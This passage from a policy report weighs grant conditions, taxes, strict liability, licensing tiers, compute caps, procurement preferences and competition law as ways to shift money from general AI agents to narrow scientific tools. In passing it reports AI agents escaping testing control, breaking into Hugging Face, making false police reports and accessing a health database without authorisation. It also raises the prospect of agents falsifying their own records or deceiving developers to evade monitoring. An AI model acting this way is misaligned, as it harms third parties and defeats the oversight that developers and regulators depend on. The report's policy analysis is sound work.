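With the earlier invented values, *s* = −1 and *g* = 3, the grant reduces risk only if *p* is below 25%. If the tool is three times as protective (*s* = −3), the limit rises to 50%. A programme for pathogen detection could probably stay well under either limit, because sampling and sequencing would use most of its budget, but a programme that pays for agents to read papers and write code might not stay under them.

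### Safeguards as conditions of a grant

A government can attach conditions to its own grants without passing a law that covers every developer. IFP suggests that funders of hazardous work consider testing for dangerous abilities, setting different levels of access, checking users' identities, and planning how to respond to incidents. The Genesis order already requires careful vetting of people who use the mission's resources. A funder could add a rule that grant holders buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

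The conditions on public support should depend on the field and on how autonomous the system is. A model that forecasts rain needs very few. For a model of human viruses, the funder could require a risk assessment before anyone publishes the weights, and keep the most sensitive training data in a restricted archive. It could also pay in stages and withhold the last payment until the assessment is complete. The Energy Department already makes some Genesis awards through agreements that allow payment by milestone.

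Argonne's plan for Genesis-Science-1 shows what a funder could ask of agents. Approved programs will run in isolated environments, the system will record its prompts and actions, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. These precautions would have been useful at Hugging Face if the isolation worked and the agents could not falsify the records. But they are part of the system around the model, so once Argonne publishes the weights, someone else can run the model without them. The laboratory acknowledges that each institution will have to enforce its own controls.

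Open publication is the most difficult condition to set on public support. It lets scientists inspect a model, repeat one another's results and work without depending on a large company, but a model published by mistake cannot be withdrawn. A sensible default would be to publish models in low-hazard fields and offer supervised access to the few that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison.

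Small projects could not afford much testing of their own, since a $100,000 assessment would use up 13% to 20% of a Phase I award. Having the funder pay for a central team would make more sense. The Department of Energy plans to provide shared tests of its models' robustness, scientific validity and safety. The central team could also collect reports of what grant holders spend on general models, which would replace the guesses about *p* with figures.

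Conditions of this kind affect only people who want the money. Most academic developers of biological models depend on grants, so funders have considerable influence over a group that has mostly worked without safeguards. Isomorphic Labs, which has raised billions of dollars from private investors, could decline to apply.

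## Taxes, liability, licences and purchasing rules

Isomorphic Labs can avoid the conditions on a grant by declining it, but taxes are compulsory. Governments can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, ban some systems, or stop buying them. A tax affects investors by raising a lab's costs, liability by adding the chance of a large loss, and a licensing requirement by delaying the product or keeping it off the market. Most policies aimed specifically at general agents were still proposals in December 2026.

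| Policy | Already adopted | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use | Federal taxes on AI companies; charges on computing or AI output |
| Liability | Consumer-protection, nuisance and negligence law | Strict liability for capable, general and autonomous systems |
| Licences and limits | Transparency and safety duties in the EU and California | Licences for the riskiest systems; a cap on computing |
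| Purchasing | Ordinary purchasing law | A preference for narrow tools |
| Competition | Merger and monopoly law, which does not test for safety | Breaking up the leading labs |

These policies would mostly act as cuts to general AI. An investor who leaves OpenAI may put the money into a robot maker or a bank, so only some share, *f*, will reach scientific tools. Each dollar withdrawn then changes risk by −*g* + *fs*. If *g* is 3 and *s* is 1, the invented values used earlier, and a tenth of the money goes to tools, the change is −2.9, close to the −3 from a pure cut.

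Money may also go abroad. Suppose a dollar spent on general AI adds 3 to risk at home but 4 in another country, because the rules there are weaker. If more than three quarters of the withdrawn money went to labs in that country, the policy would increase total risk.

### Taxing computing or risky uses

A factory that pays nothing for the damage its smoke does will produce too much smoke. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this by making the factory bear the cost. Faivre and Cen extend the argument to catastrophic risk in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), since frontier labs keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. They expect a taxed company to do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices. Higher prices can also reduce harm, because customers buy less.

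In a hypothetical example, an investor compares a general lab with a company that makes scientific tools. The lab spends $10 billion, including $6 billion on computing, and expects to earn $13 billion. The tool company spends $1 billion, including $0.1 billion on computing, and expects to earn $1.25 billion. Two fifths of the lab's earnings come from agents that work without human approval.

| Policy | Return on the general lab | Return on the tool company |
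|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30% | 25% |
| 10% tax on computing | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| The same tax, with half passed on to customers | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| 10% charge on earnings from unsupervised agents | 24.8% | 25% |

A computing tax of just over 8% would be enough to make the tool company the better investment if neither company could raise its prices. But many investors in general AI hope for far more than a 30% return. If the lab expected to earn $30 billion, the 10% tax would lower its return from 200% to 183%, and few investors would leave.

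The charge on unsupervised agents is better aimed at loss of control, because a lab can avoid it by having people approve what its agents do. It would also be easier to evade, because a company could add an approval button that customers press without reading. Tax inspectors would then have to judge whether anyone was really supervising the agent.

Computing is easier to measure, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests taxing the number of operations each company uses. It also discusses a "token tax" on the output that AI companies sell, which Korinek and his fellow economist Lee Lockwood proposed. Both would tax a harmless use, such as a translation, as much as a dangerous one of the same size, such as an attack on a server. University researchers who study the faults of large models would also have to pay.

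The right tax rate is also unknown. In principle, a tax on general AI should equal the harm that another dollar of spending does to other people, which is *g* expressed in money. Faivre and Cen regard the probability and size of a catastrophe as speculative, so a government would have to choose a rate without a good estimate of either.

Lawmakers have adopted much less ambitious measures. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It is easy to collect because electricity use is metered, but it applies equally to a data centre that runs Claude and one that runs a weather model, and developers can avoid it by building in another state. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. This would redistribute existing wealth without making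 the next training run more expensive, although investors might fear that Congress would repeat the tax.

Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because the Senate can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The revenue could also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive up to $10 million for 2026, while the hypothetical lab alone would pay $600 million in tax.

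### Strict liability

Liability for accidents is usually fault-based, so a victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the company's activity caused the harm. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for creating or operating systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from either the model's developer or the business that ran the agent.

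Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe exceptions, called safe harbours, where the ordinary rule would still apply. A developer could claim one by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, and a regulator or accredited auditor would have to approve the case. A developer whose system used little enough computing would only need to supply credible estimates. This limit would be at least ten times lower than Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. Evo 2 used about a fortieth of that, so its developers could qualify without saying anything about what the model can do with viruses.

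Applying strict liability only to general agents would make narrow tools more attractive to investors. If a general agent had a 2% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, strict liability would cost its owner an average of $400 million a year. The maker of a narrow model would pay only if someone proved that the maker's carelessness had caused harm.

For the largest harms, the incentive is much weaker, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion. Aguirre would partly close this gap by making executives and directors personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale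 harm in the long run, but thinks governments can introduce it while they prepare regulation.

Aguirre's definition of "passive" guards against labs relabelling agents as tools. A system counts as passive only if its ability to act would remain very limited even after modest modification. A lab therefore could not sell a planning model as a tool and leave customers to add a few lines of code that carry out its plans. Courts would also have the record of what a system did, which is harder to disguise than a product description.

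### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The case tests how much a government can do without strict liability. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares.

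Much of California's argument is about fault. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was foreseeable, because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, which supports the claim about poor oversight. Under Aguirre's rule, California could recover damages without proving any of this.

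California wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties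 against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted the marketing communications separately.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to investors than the fine, because it could delay every later product. In August, before the suit, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A group of states had written to the company earlier that month, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had been badly embarrassed, so it's hard to say how much the legal threat contributed to the decision.

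Enforcement depends on evidence that the developer holds. California has accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove what the company knew, but would still have to find out whose agent caused the damage.

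Four non-profit groups brought a broader case four days before California brought its own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the same state law. It cites incidents such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

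Such an order would drastically cut general AI, so the groups probably face a harder task than the state. Private plaintiffs under this law must normally show that they themselves lost money or property. Both cases were only weeks old in early December.

Moving abroad gives an AI developer limited protection against liability. A lab that trained its models in another country would still risk its Californian business if its agents did harm in California. But a victim could struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with no American property, especially one that had published its model for anyone to download.

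### Licences and computing limits

A licence can prevent harm that courts could not compensate afterwards. Aguirre proposes sorting AI systems into five tiers, based on how many of his three properties they have to a high degree.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case, if the risk and use call for it |
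| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | The same, with stronger guarantees and an off switch that no one can remove |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited |

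A stricter earlier version (Future of Life Institute, 2025) called for government safety audits of every Tier 1 system, including AlphaFold, and mathematical proof that a Tier 3 system could be controlled. A small company with one protein model might have struggled to pay for audits in every country where the model had users.

The tiers would let tools reach the market sooner than general agents, as well as at lower cost. If an investor requires a 30% annual return, a two-year wait for approval would reduce the present value of a general agent's earnings by 41%, while a weather model in Tier 1 might not have to wait.

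Because the scheme ignores the hazard of a model's domain, it can put a more dangerous model in a lower tier. Aguirre lists MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in Tier 2. A narrow model that designed viruses as well as an expert would be in Tier 1, though regulators could still demand a safety case for it.

#### Rules already in force

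Neither the European Union nor California requires a licence to train a general model. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

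California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a lab that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would be exempt from them. Developers above that threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

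Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under the category for models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This gap in SB 53 helps explain why California turned to its older laws.

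| Rule | Status | Limit (FLOP) | Evo 2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | In force | 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Below | Above |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | Proposed | 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| Aguirre's cap | Proposed | 10²⁷ | Below | Half the limit |

The limits separate general models from scientific ones, but they miss hazardous biological tools that need little computing. The separation may not last. If compute for the largest biological models grew threefold a year from Evo 2's level, it would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2026 and would reach Aguirre's cap in about 2030.

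#### What a cap would stop

Leading general models have probably passed the cap already. If their compute has grown as fast as Epoch AI estimated, the largest models at the end of 2026 have used four to five and a half times the limit. The cap applies to the compute behind any output, so it would cover existing models as well as new ones. Customers would lose the strongest assistants along with the strongest agents.

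The Future of Life Institute replied in February 2025 that tools built for specific problems could supply almost all the benefits people expect from more general AI. The claim is plausible for cancer diagnosis, one of the institute's examples, but less convincing for mathematics, where general models have since overtaken specialised ones.

Scientific tools could also come under the cap through their connections with general models. Aguirre's accounting method includes every calculation that could have affected an output. A model's total therefore includes the compute of any model it was built from or whose output it was trained on. The total for LOGOS, for example, would include the compute of its underlying language model. The method would also treat agents that exchange messages as connected, so a lab could not avoid the speed limit by splitting a large system into thousands of agents.

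The cap would affect investors by removing the reward for very large training runs, but they would still have many other uses for their money. At the prices assumed earlier for Evo 2, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.7 billion, so OpenAI's $122 billion round would pay for about 70 such runs. Aguirre expects labs to put the money into smaller and more specialised systems. Labs might instead spend it on better agents, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from the software around the model.

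Enforcement could rely on the chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved partners, or stop working until a regulator renewed permission. This would be far easier than inspecting software, which anyone can copy. But chips keep getting faster, so the rules would cover ever smaller clusters. Better algorithms could also make a model dangerous with less computing than the cap allows.

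A cap in one country would send some training runs elsewhere, so Aguirre wants an agreement that includes at least the United States and China. The Future of Life Institute argues that no country would gain from going ahead alone, because an uncontrollable system threatens its own builders most. This argument will not persuade a government that thinks it can control the system, and that country's laboratories would welcome investment displaced by a cap elsewhere.

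### Buying narrow tools where they will do

Public bodies can decide what they buy without regulating anyone else. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that public bodies prefer a narrow tool whenever one can do the job and they have the data, methods and expertise to build it. The paper is mainly about British policing, and more about errors in public decisions than about agents that escape control.

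Its main argument is that building a narrow tool forces people to deal with safety. Developers of a face-matching program have to decide what a correct match is, collect labelled examples and measure the errors. They can then check whether the program makes more errors with one ethnic group than another. A police force that asks a language model to summarise a case can skip all these steps, and there may be no agreed standard for a good summary.

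Relins and Birks also doubt that human review solves the problem. An officer can weigh a narrow tool's score against other facts about the case, but may have to read the whole file to find an omission in a model's fluent summary, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

The preference has exceptions for cases where the data for a narrow tool doesn't exist, the task is too new, or development costs too much. Relins and Birks expect many such cases, and want agencies to record why they needed a general model so that convenience alone doesn't justify using one. For policing, they recommend pausing operational use of general models until researchers have suitable ways to test them.

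The proposal handles relabelling well because it classifies a system by its underlying model. A chatbot that only answers questions about parking fines still counts as general if it runs on Claude, and so does any system in which a general model performs even one step. A laboratory agent that calls AlphaFold is therefore general. LOGOS would also count as general even though it only returns designs, and that seems too strict if the buyer's concern is autonomy.

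Officials would need to know which model each product uses, and they could make disclosure a condition of the contract. They would find it harder to control staff who use assistants on their own initiative, and Relins and Birks identify such use as a major source of adoption. The rule is unlikely to drive investment abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to meet the same conditions.

A purchasing rule would barely affect the largest labs, but it could help toolmakers a great deal. Suppose a lab sells $50 billion worth of AI a year, a tenth of it to public bodies, and the rule diverts a fifth of those sales to makers of narrow tools. The lab would lose 2% of its revenue, or $1 billion. That is about 36 times what Boltz had raised by January 2026, so contracts of that size could persuade investors to back many small companies. The rule would be somewhat less convenient for the public, and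 the harm would be greater where services chose poor narrow tools. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has a record of serious failures in criminal justice.

### Competition law

Breaking up a leading lab would spread capital more widely without moving any of it to science. If a court divided OpenAI into two companies, both could keep copies of its models and continue building agents. The same money would then support more competitors, and in models of AI races, labs with more competitors usually take less care. Two companies instead of one would also have to protect the weights from theft. The main benefit would be a lower chance that one group controlled a system nobody else could match.

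A government could also break up a company without adding a competitor, for example by separating a model developer from the cloud business that supplies its chips. The developer would then have to rent computing on the open market, which might slow it down, but rival labs could gain better access to the chips it gave up.

Existing law gives authorities little control over the largest funding rounds. They can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, but an investor who buys a small stake usually does not gain control of the company. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, although Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. Most of the money OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026 would be even harder to challenge, because it came from many investors in exchange for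 new shares.

Authorities have more power over acquisitions. They could try to stop frontier labs from buying companies such as Coefficient Bio. That would keep more scientific developers independent. But people who fund a startup often hope to sell it to a larger company. If that became impossible, some would not invest, and scientific toolmakers could end up with less money.
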